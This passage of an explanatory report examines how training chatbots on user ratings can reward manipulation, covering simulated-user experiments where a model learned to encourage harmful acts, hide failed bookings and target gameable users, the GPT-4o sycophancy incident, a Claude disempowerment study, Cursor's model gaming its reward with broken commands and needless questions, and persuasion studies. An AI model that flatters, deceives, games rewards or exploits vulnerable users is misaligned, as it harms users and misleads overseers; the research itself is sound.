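The targeted policy gets 0.005 more approvals per rated reply, or 5,000 more per million. A developer who looks only at the average would see a slight improvement.

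The result depends on the model being able to tell users apart. If it had to treat everyone the same, training would reward manipulation only if more than two-thirds of users were gameable. If it can identify gameable users perfectly, training rewards manipulating them, however few there are. The argument therefore applies particularly to systems that know a lot about individuals.

### Objections to the argument

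**Other training signals could weaken the incentive to manipulate.** Besides user scores, companies use paid raters, automatic checks and examples of good conduct, any of which could outweigh a user's thumbs-up. In the example, manipulating a gameable user gains 0.25, so a penalty averaging more than 0.25 per manipulative reply would remove the incentive. An automatic check that caught 27% of such replies and scored them zero would be enough. However, manipulative replies that the check tends to miss would still score higher than honest ones, so training could favour them. Companies also have reasons to give user feedback more weight, since it costs them nothing to collect and fits their commercial interests.

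Users sometimes punish a chatbot that misleads them, but they usually rate a reply before they know its consequences, and some consequences never become visible. If a chatbot says a program works and the program crashes, the user finds out within seconds. But a user whose assistant says it has booked a flight may give a thumbs-up long before discovering that there is no ticket. Advice about a marriage or a career may take years to go wrong, and the user may never blame the chatbot.

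**A model may not learn to manipulate users even if training would reward it.** Training can reinforce only the replies that a model actually produces, and a model with good safety training rarely produces manipulative ones. But training can lead to manipulation in small steps. If a slightly too flattering reply gets a better score, such replies become more common, and some of the next batch are even more flattering. Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model that came across new behaviour only by random sampling, and it still learned harmful behaviour from simulated users. Training therefore tends to produce behaviour it can reach through a series of small improvements, not everything that would raise the score.

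**A model cannot reliably tell who is gameable.** Mistakes are expensive in the example. Manipulating a gameable user gains 0.25, and manipulating anyone else loses 0.50. The model should therefore manipulate a user only if the probability that they are gameable, p, satisfies

0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.70

which means that p must be above two-thirds. Because gameable users are rare, this is demanding. Even if the model recognised every one of them, it could afford to misjudge only about 1% of the other users.

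Stored memory makes such accuracy more plausible. Dash and colleagues found notes about users' loneliness or reliance on ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that such notes predict who is gameable, but they are much better evidence than a single question about dinner. The model also doesn't need an explicit label, since Williams and colleagues report that their results held when the user descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible. Training on feedback from paid raters is safer in this respect. Paid raters can be fooled too, but a model normally knows nothing about the particular person who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

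A model can learn to manipulate gameable users even if doing so raises its average score by only 0.005. In a conversation with one of these users, the manipulative reply scores 0.25 more than the honest one, and training adjusts the weights based on such conversations. If the model can distinguish these conversations from the rest, training on the other 98% of users does not cancel what it learns. However, there are few such conversations to learn from, so a small model or a short training run might not pick up the pattern.

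The argument is therefore a good reason to expect some pressure towards targeted manipulation when training relies heavily on user feedback and the model has detailed information about users. We can't tell from it how often a real product will manipulate anyone.

### When the system can change what people want

The gameable users discussed so far have fixed reactions. A system that interacts with people for months may also change what they approve of, which makes it unclear what a good score means.

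*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training maximises her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant does that. Alice ends up content with eating fast food, which would have horrified her earlier self.

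The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning cannot describe the problem. In a Markov decision process, the standard model, a system in state s takes an action a, which leads to a new state, and a fixed function R scores each step. The system tries to maximise the expected value of

R(step 1) + R(step 2) + … + R(step H)

where H, the horizon, is the number of steps that count. Carroll and colleagues replace R with R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as s. The same action can then get a different score depending on which version of the person judges it.

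In the simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He initially hates them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Converting him is therefore the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps.

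Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, then changing them always yields a higher total score over a long enough horizon, because the higher scores continue after any temporary loss from changing them.

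Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to address this by choosing more carefully whose judgement counts, and found problems with all of them. Four of the eight illustrate the difficulty.

| Whose scores count | Similar existing practice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time | The system gains by converting Bob |
| The person at the end | Common forms of training on human ratings | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves afterwards |
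| The person at the start | Learning someone's preferences once, then training on them | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| Every version of the person | None; the researchers propose it | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

Counting only the original person's scores can also lead to influence, even though it seems the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and to remain one even though he is unhappy.

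Not all influence is bad. A mathematics tutor that never changed what its pupils believed would be useless, and people may ask a system to make them more interested in a subject. The formal model can show that a system has an incentive to change someone, but not whether the change is legitimate, because the same equations could describe Bob's conversion to a conspiracy theory or to a sensible opinion.

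### When an effect today earns a reward tomorrow

Learning across sessions can link a reply to scores that come much later. Suppose a chatbot makes a user doubt her own judgement. She dislikes this, so she gives the session 0.65 instead of her usual 0.70. But she now relies on the chatbot more and gives each of the next ten sessions 0.75. Training on each session's score separately would discourage the behaviour, but training on the total would reward it, because the 11 scores add up to 8.15 instead of the 7.70 the chatbot would have received if it had not undermined her confidence.

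For this to happen, the effect on the user has to last, and the later scores have to influence training on the earlier reply. The change in the user persists between sessions even if the chatbot has no stored memory, but memory lets the chatbot recognise her and continue where it stopped.

A developer might try to prevent manipulation by training only on immediate scores, but this removes only some of the incentives for it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a click now but makes people trust the service less later. A system trained to maximize only the next click will choose clickbait, while one trained on longer-term results might not.

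Short-sighted training can also reward long-term effects by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. This change in users is an example of **auto-induced distributional shift**, in which an algorithm's behaviour alters the data it later receives. The incentive to cause such a shift can be hidden, meaning that training would never teach the algorithm to act on it, but a change in the training method can reveal it.

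They tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns 0.5 more immediately but reduces the next reward by 1. The program was trained only on the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. Cooperating would mean it had learned to increase its future rewards, as a recommender does when it makes its users easier to predict. With ordinary training, programs almost never learned to cooperate.

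The researchers then added an outer loop, in which they trained many copies of the program and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many programs now cooperated, although the rewards had not changed. Programs that had cooperated a step earlier had higher scores when the researchers compared them, so the outer loop copied them. In another test, a different learning method sometimes led to cooperation without an outer loop.

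In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. They had built the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests. The result therefore shows only that a training method can amplify such changes, not how much real readers change.

A chatbot company could create a similar outer loop without meaning to. If it gives several versions to different groups of users for a month and keeps the version whose users return most often, it may select one that makes people dependent, even if it trained every version on single replies.

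Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different environment at every step, so that it would not benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked well in the games but not in the news simulation. A per-user adapter, by contrast, is always used with the same person, so whatever it does to her affects its later scores.

Rewarding language models across many sessions is still mostly a theoretical concern. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, possibly because the longer training was unstable.

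### If the model has no intentions

This argument does not assume that a model wants anything. Training can select manipulative replies because they score well, which is also why the outer loop selected cooperative programs. A companion app might discourage users from saying goodbye only because replies that did so were followed by longer conversations in its training data.

Under a definition that requires intention, such an app does not manipulate its users. That seems to be a weakness of the definition, since the user stays up too late whether or not anyone intended it. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids the problem by defining manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator chooses a method of influence without regard to whether it shows the other person good reasons. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* applies this idea to technology in terms of the function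 a design serves. A website can have the function of steering its visitors even if nobody intended it. Training on approval fits this description well, because it rewards a reply for pleasing the user whether or not the reply gave good reasons.

If the model has no intentions, people are responsible for what it does. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers remain responsible for safety even when a system behaves in ways they did not expect. Intent can still matter legally. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) notes that the European Union's rules concern manipulative techniques used "purposefully", and suggests interpreting that word to mean a systematic pattern of behaviour rather than humanlike reasoning.

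Researchers can look for such a pattern by sending the model the same request from two users who differ only in how lonely or trusting they seem, then comparing the replies. This doesn't require knowing what goes on inside the model. Reading the model's written reasoning is less reliable. Williams and colleagues found reasoning that looked like plans to manipulate users, but cautioned that it may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

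Intent would affect what happens after a developer blocks one manipulative tactic. A system that plans might switch to another tactic straight away. A system that has only learned a habit would not, but it may learn another tactic if the developer trains it again on the same kind of feedback.

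## Experiments and incidents in which training on user reactions went wrong

If the argument from training is right, a model trained on user feedback should begin to manipulate the users who reward manipulation. Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 with simulated users. Three companies have since published evidence from products with real users, though it shows less clearly what the training caused.

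### Training on simulated thumbs

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it, spread over 28 settings. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model replied to simulated users. In some settings the user answered and the model replied again.
2. Another model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
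3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Most runs had 160 conversations per setting in each round, which gives ten of each.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The method suits chatbot companies because it can use a thumbs-up on a single reply, whereas the usual methods need people to compare two replies to the same message.

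The 28 settings belonged to four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Settings | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy, with a user tempted to do something harmful | 12 | Supporting the temptation | To encourage theft, violence and drug use |
| Booking, with a tool that always fails out of the user's sight | 4 | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
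| Advice, with a user who is unsure about a risky act | 8 | The user doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics, with a user whose question hints at their views | 4 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist who was spending too much on scratch cards asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In an advice conversation, it told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of an immunosuppressant wouldn't make much difference.

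Some of the learned behavior carried over to situations outside the training. For example, a model trained only on the advice conversations also lied about failed bookings.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

In these first runs, every simulated user was gameable. That is plausible for bookings, because users can't see errors that the assistant hides. It is much less plausible for therapy, where many people would give a good rating to unwelcome advice that they knew was right. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mixed groups of users, including one in which only 2% were gameable.

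Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote notes about each user, which the chatbot read as its memory of that person. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the other users were independent and made their own decisions. The model that played the users also had separate instructions for how each type should rate replies.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It treated gameable users about as badly when they were rare as when they were common.

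To illustrate this, the researchers gave the trained model the same message twice from a man called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. They changed only the character traits in the notes about him. When the notes described him as independent, the model offered to help him look for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife needed to be more submissive.

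A note that calls someone gullible makes them unusually easy to identify, so the researchers also tested harder versions, in which half the users were gameable. One version had no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to tell the users apart after one message but did so easily after two. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify gameable users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

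In a third version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target people who liked red, and it did so faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that a safety-trained model is more careful with someone it has been told is gullible. This result is worrying because a developer might think to check how a model treats lonely or anxious people, but would have no reason to check how it treats people who like red.

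The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit a link between users' notes and their ratings, but the researchers created that link, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users' notes contain one. Errors would also lower the model's ratings more if gameable users were rare. If 2% of users were gameable, and the model still acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with others, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with users who aren't gameable. The researchers expect these rates to depend on how many users are gameable.

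### Why the obvious fixes failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety training. In every round, they mixed in examples from public datasets that show a model which replies are harmless. This made little difference, even when three-quarters of the training data came from one of these datasets.

They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations before training and removed the ones it rated harmful. They tried giving the judge a short instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried keeping the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits did not reliably add up when versions were combined.

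In the booking conversations, filtering changed the form of the deception. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. Without the judge, the trained model invented a weekend pass and a price. With the judge, it agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer, still without mentioning that the booking tool had failed. A user would soon discover that a pass did not exist, but might never learn why the assistant had advised against buying one.

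The judge missed many such replies, even though its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. In the therapy and politics conversations, it removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still became harmful after training only on borderline conversations that the judge let through. If slightly worse replies keep getting slightly better ratings, a model can apparently extend that pattern to replies far worse than any it trained on.

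Standard tests gave little warning. Two measured sycophancy and one measured toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much the model's assessment of a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it or have written it. Higher scores are worse.

| Model | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxic language |
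|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, probably because the tests contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. The model with added safety data looked much safer than the original, but it still encouraged users to harm themselves.

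Questioning a trained model was no more informative. It answered that recommending drugs was never excusable, but it recommended methamphetamine when the notes described a user who depended on the chatbot. When it had to write out its reasoning first, it almost always found a way to justify the harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme case, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that the drug would kill the user, but only one of 20 replies advised him not to take it.

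### How realistic the experiment was

Several features of the experiment made harm more likely than it would be in a real product. The researchers chose situations in which they expected problems. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk in the advice conversations always enjoyed it. The main runs trained the model only on user ratings and a small penalty for long replies, while companies combine many signals. The simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also more consistent than real ones, because they always went to the conversations with the highest and lowest scores.

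The researchers repeated the training with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, and harmful behaviour increased in all of them. The largest has 27 billion weights, more than three times as many as the Llama model, so the effect is not limited to models as small as Llama. The most capable models of 2026 are much larger and have more safety training, which could make them harder to corrupt. But they are also better at working out what a person is like from a few messages, which could make the problem worse.

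The researchers did not train on real people's reactions, which would have been expensive and, in conversations about addiction or violence, probably unethical. For evidence involving real people, they cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. The evaluators were not the models' users, and the stakes were lower.

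Some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts came from companies known to train on user feedback. One case involved a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and another involved a man who died by suicide. These cases are only weak evidence that the training was responsible, because a chatbot can encourage a distressed person for other reasons and nobody has compared these companies' models with and without the training.

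### ChatGPT's flattering update

The clearest case in a major product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat (2025), the company wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive. Instead, ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea, and users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans.

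OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The programmer Willison (2025) thought it had little substance but quoted its main admission, that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It reported that the update had flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had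 been keeping sycophancy in check.

Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on the thumbs ratings. The total score is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight on users' thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
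| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training favours honest replies until thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have more than 40% of the weight, after which it favours flattering ones. A developer who increases that weight gradually might therefore see no warning before the preferred reply changes. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

Memory seems to have played a smaller role. OpenAI had seen a user's stored memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

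OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But it compared them with other users on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and how much they used the model. A model that has learned in training to earn thumbs-up is likely to score well on a test that counts them.

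Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release finished, the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users rate the model well.

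The episode supports the argument about training in one important respect, because OpenAI's product began to please people at their expense after the company added users' ratings to its training. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the ratings, so the new reward may have been the main cause or only one of several.

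The flattery was a change in ChatGPT's default personality, and OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to single out susceptible users, so the incident is not evidence of targeting. A general change is also easier to notice than a targeted one. Millions of people saw this one within days, whereas a change that affected only 2% of them might have looked like a few strange anecdotes.

### How people rate harmful conversations with Claude

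OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies but gave no figures. Anthropic has published some evidence about its own users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Claude models sorted and summarised the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read users' chats.

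The study concerns disempowerment, which it defines as the extent to which a person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. This is broader than manipulation because it covers users who willingly hand over their decisions. A single chat rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user, on a scale from none to severe.

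Severe cases were rare. Claude confirmed a delusion, invented information or did something similar in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Both percentages are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chat to report it.

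The risk depended strongly on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% about software. When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it usually did so by confirming what the user already thought, and seldom by making things up. Typically a user asked for reassurance, received it and then went further.

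The worse a user's circumstances seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them, and the more often it seemed to have done so. This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding targeting in a real product. A simpler explanation is that people in a crisis ask different questions, such as whether a partner is abusive or whether someone is following them, and those questions leave more room for a harmful answer. The study did not test whether Claude would have answered a less vulnerable person differently.

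The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret.

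This finding suggests that real people reward some replies that harm them and withdraw their approval only once they notice the harm, which the argument about training assumes. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and the study could not show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone may give a thumbs-up because Claude was kind or wrote well, and the people who rate conversations are not typical of all users.

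A final experiment tested whether Anthropic's own training would pass this preference on. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons between replies, to pick the best answer from increasingly large samples. If the preference model had tended to score disempowering replies higher, their share of the picked answers would have risen as the samples grew, but it hardly changed in either direction.

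This preference model, which Anthropic trains to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, therefore neither copied nor corrected the bias in users' ratings. The result fits OpenAI's account, in which other signals limited sycophancy until users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gained more influence.

Disempowering conversations also became more common in the rated data over the year, especially from about June 2025. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers do not attribute the increase to any change in training.

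### A coding model that learned to avoid bad scores

Cursor trains on live use far more often than the large chatbot companies are known to. It can release a new version of Composer, its coding model, every five hours. Its software collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into a reward. Cursor described this system in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. The company prefers real users because simulated ones inevitably differ from them. That difference is also the main weakness of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, which used simulated users.

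According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after the training, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for replies. But the model also learned two ways to get more reward without doing better work. It issued broken commands to its tools, which let it avoid a negative reward, and it delayed making edits by asking unnecessary questions.

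Both tricks make sense if a failed attempt costs more than no attempt. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If the model has a 30% chance of getting a difficult edit right, trying it earns an average of

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

so it does better to ask a question, even a pointless one. The same is true whenever its chance of success is below 50%.

A developer can remove the incentive for broken commands by counting them as failures. Unnecessary questions are harder to discourage, because some questions save the user a lot of work, and penalizing every question would teach the model to guess.

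These tricks show that training on real users' behaviour can reinforce something nobody intended, even in programming, where mistakes are comparatively easy to spot. They are not manipulation in the sense used here, because they did not exploit anyone's weaknesses. Frequent updates help a company fix unintended behaviour quickly, but leave less time to notice it. OpenAI needed two days to be sure its update had gone wrong, and in that time Cursor could release nine more versions, each trained partly on users' reactions to the previous one.

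### How strong the evidence is

The only good evidence for targeted manipulation comes from simulations. Williams and colleagues controlled which simulated users rewarded which behavior, and models from two companies learned harmful behavior. The experiments in which only a minority of users were gameable used just the Llama model and the therapy conversations, so there is less evidence that models target such users than that they learn harmful behavior in general.

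The evidence from real products is weaker and concerns milder behaviour. Cursor's model exploited its reward, and ChatGPT became more flattering after OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence. The public explanation of each case comes largely from the company itself. The Claude study shows that people often approve of conversations that may harm them, but it did not involve training a model on that approval.

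None of this work shows that a product has learned to pick out susceptible users and treat them worse, but it would probably have missed such behaviour. OpenAI looked at overall reactions, and Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, without following the same person over time. A company that trains on ratings could look for targeting by comparing replies to users who differ only in how susceptible they seem, and checking whether the differences grow from one model version to the next.

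## Whether knowing a person makes a model more persuasive

Many warnings about chatbot memory assume that a model is more persuasive when it knows the person it is talking to. Ireri, for example, argues that memory improves personalisation and that personalisation makes a model more persuasive, until it becomes hard to tell a useful assistant from a manipulative one. Researchers disagree about whether personalisation makes models much more persuasive. Language models can already change strangers' minds, so personal data matters here only if it makes them more persuasive than they are without it.

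### How to measure what personal data adds

The cleanest test assigns people at random to talk to the same model either with or without information about them. Everyone states an opinion before and after the conversation, and the researchers calculate

effect of personal data = average change with the data − average change without it

Testing whether personal data makes a model more persuasive requires comparing the model with and without that data. Comparing a personalised model with a human persuader is not enough, because the model might have done just as well without the data. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes how omitting the comparison with an unpersonalised model can mislead. In three political experiments by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot tailored its answers to participants' preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as its most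 effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that got untailored answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

Few early studies could show whether knowing a person makes a model more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation.

### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) directly compared debaters who had personal information about their opponents with debaters who did not. The researchers ran 600 debates with 900 people on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment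 status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to choose convincing arguments.

The main result is that when GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With odds of 1.812 to 1, GPT-4 does better in 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%, of the cases where it and a human differ, compared with half if they were equally persuasive. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

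The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The facts raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%, so the trial is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Each group in this comparison had only 150 debates.

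GPT-4 may also have had little room to use the facts about its opponent. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its arguments scored very similarly on measures such as tone and analytical language whether or not it had those facts.

### Political conversations with 77,000 people

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gives a more precise answer. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

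The researchers tested three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, they put the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it in the model's context. In another, they trained models on conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political facts about the participant. In the most sophisticated, a reward model used all of the data to pick the reply it predicted would most persuade that participant.

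Personal data increased persuasiveness by an average of 0.43 points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The gain never exceeded one point for any method in any experiment. Other changes to the models had larger effects.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
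| Using a reward model to pick persuasive replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

The average conversation changed opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data increased the effect by about 5%. The number of factual claims was a much better predictor of how persuasive a model would be. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points, so personal data added roughly as much as one and a half more claims.

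*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also found that the amount of information mattered, but it was not designed to test personalisation. Its four experiments compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The models changed political opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and wrote 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. Models restricted to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, so a model can be very persuasive even to a user who keeps memory turned off.

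### Tailoring that helps and tailoring that backfires

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies, with 1,788 people in total, in which messages ChatGPT wrote to suit the reader's psychological profile were more influential than other messages. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the debate study, lists other trials with mixed results. Political adverts rewritten to fit readers' personalities were slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to readers' demographics and politics.

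Tailoring can also make a model less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues had 407 people decide whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. It explained these arguments to some participants with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and it used praise and emojis with some.

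The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring and warmth each made it less persuasive, and an assistant with both was more persuasive than one with either alone, but no more persuasive than the plain one. With every version, most of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat. However, the tailored assistant told people that it was basing its explanation on their background. A persuader that used the same information without mentioning it might do better.

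Using wrong information about a person seems to make a message less persuasive than using none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals in two studies. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies, but messages personalised for the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both. Stored memories can be out of date or describe someone else, so a model that relied on them would sometimes be less persuasive as a result.

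### The Reddit experiment

According to Ireri, a University of Zurich team ran an experiment on personalised persuasion in 2024 by posting AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. A language model guessed each recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and the replies used these guesses. The recipients did not know they were in an experiment. After a backlash from Reddit users, the researchers decided not to publish.

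Their preliminary results suggested that personalised messages were up to six times as persuasive as messages written by people. This figure is very weak evidence. It compares a model's messages with human ones, so it does not show what the personal data added, and there is no published paper in which outsiders can check the analysis. The experiment shows that someone can build such profiles from public posts without access to a chatbot's memory, and that people object strongly when they find out.

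### Why the results differ

**The kind of data.** Most trials gave models a few demographic facts or answers to a short questionnaire. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to someone's demographics should not work if the person doesn't care much about them. Ana's age and education would not explain much about why she hesitates over a job offer. Months of her chats might show that she is afraid of letting her colleagues down, which would be far more useful to someone who wanted to influence her. None of the trials described so far gave a model information like that.

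A model that starts a conversation without personal data soon gets some, because people explain what they think and why. In a trial, this narrows the gap between the group whose model was given personal data and the group whose model wasn't. A model that writes only a single message can't learn about the reader this way, which may be one reason why Matz and colleagues found a benefit from personal data.

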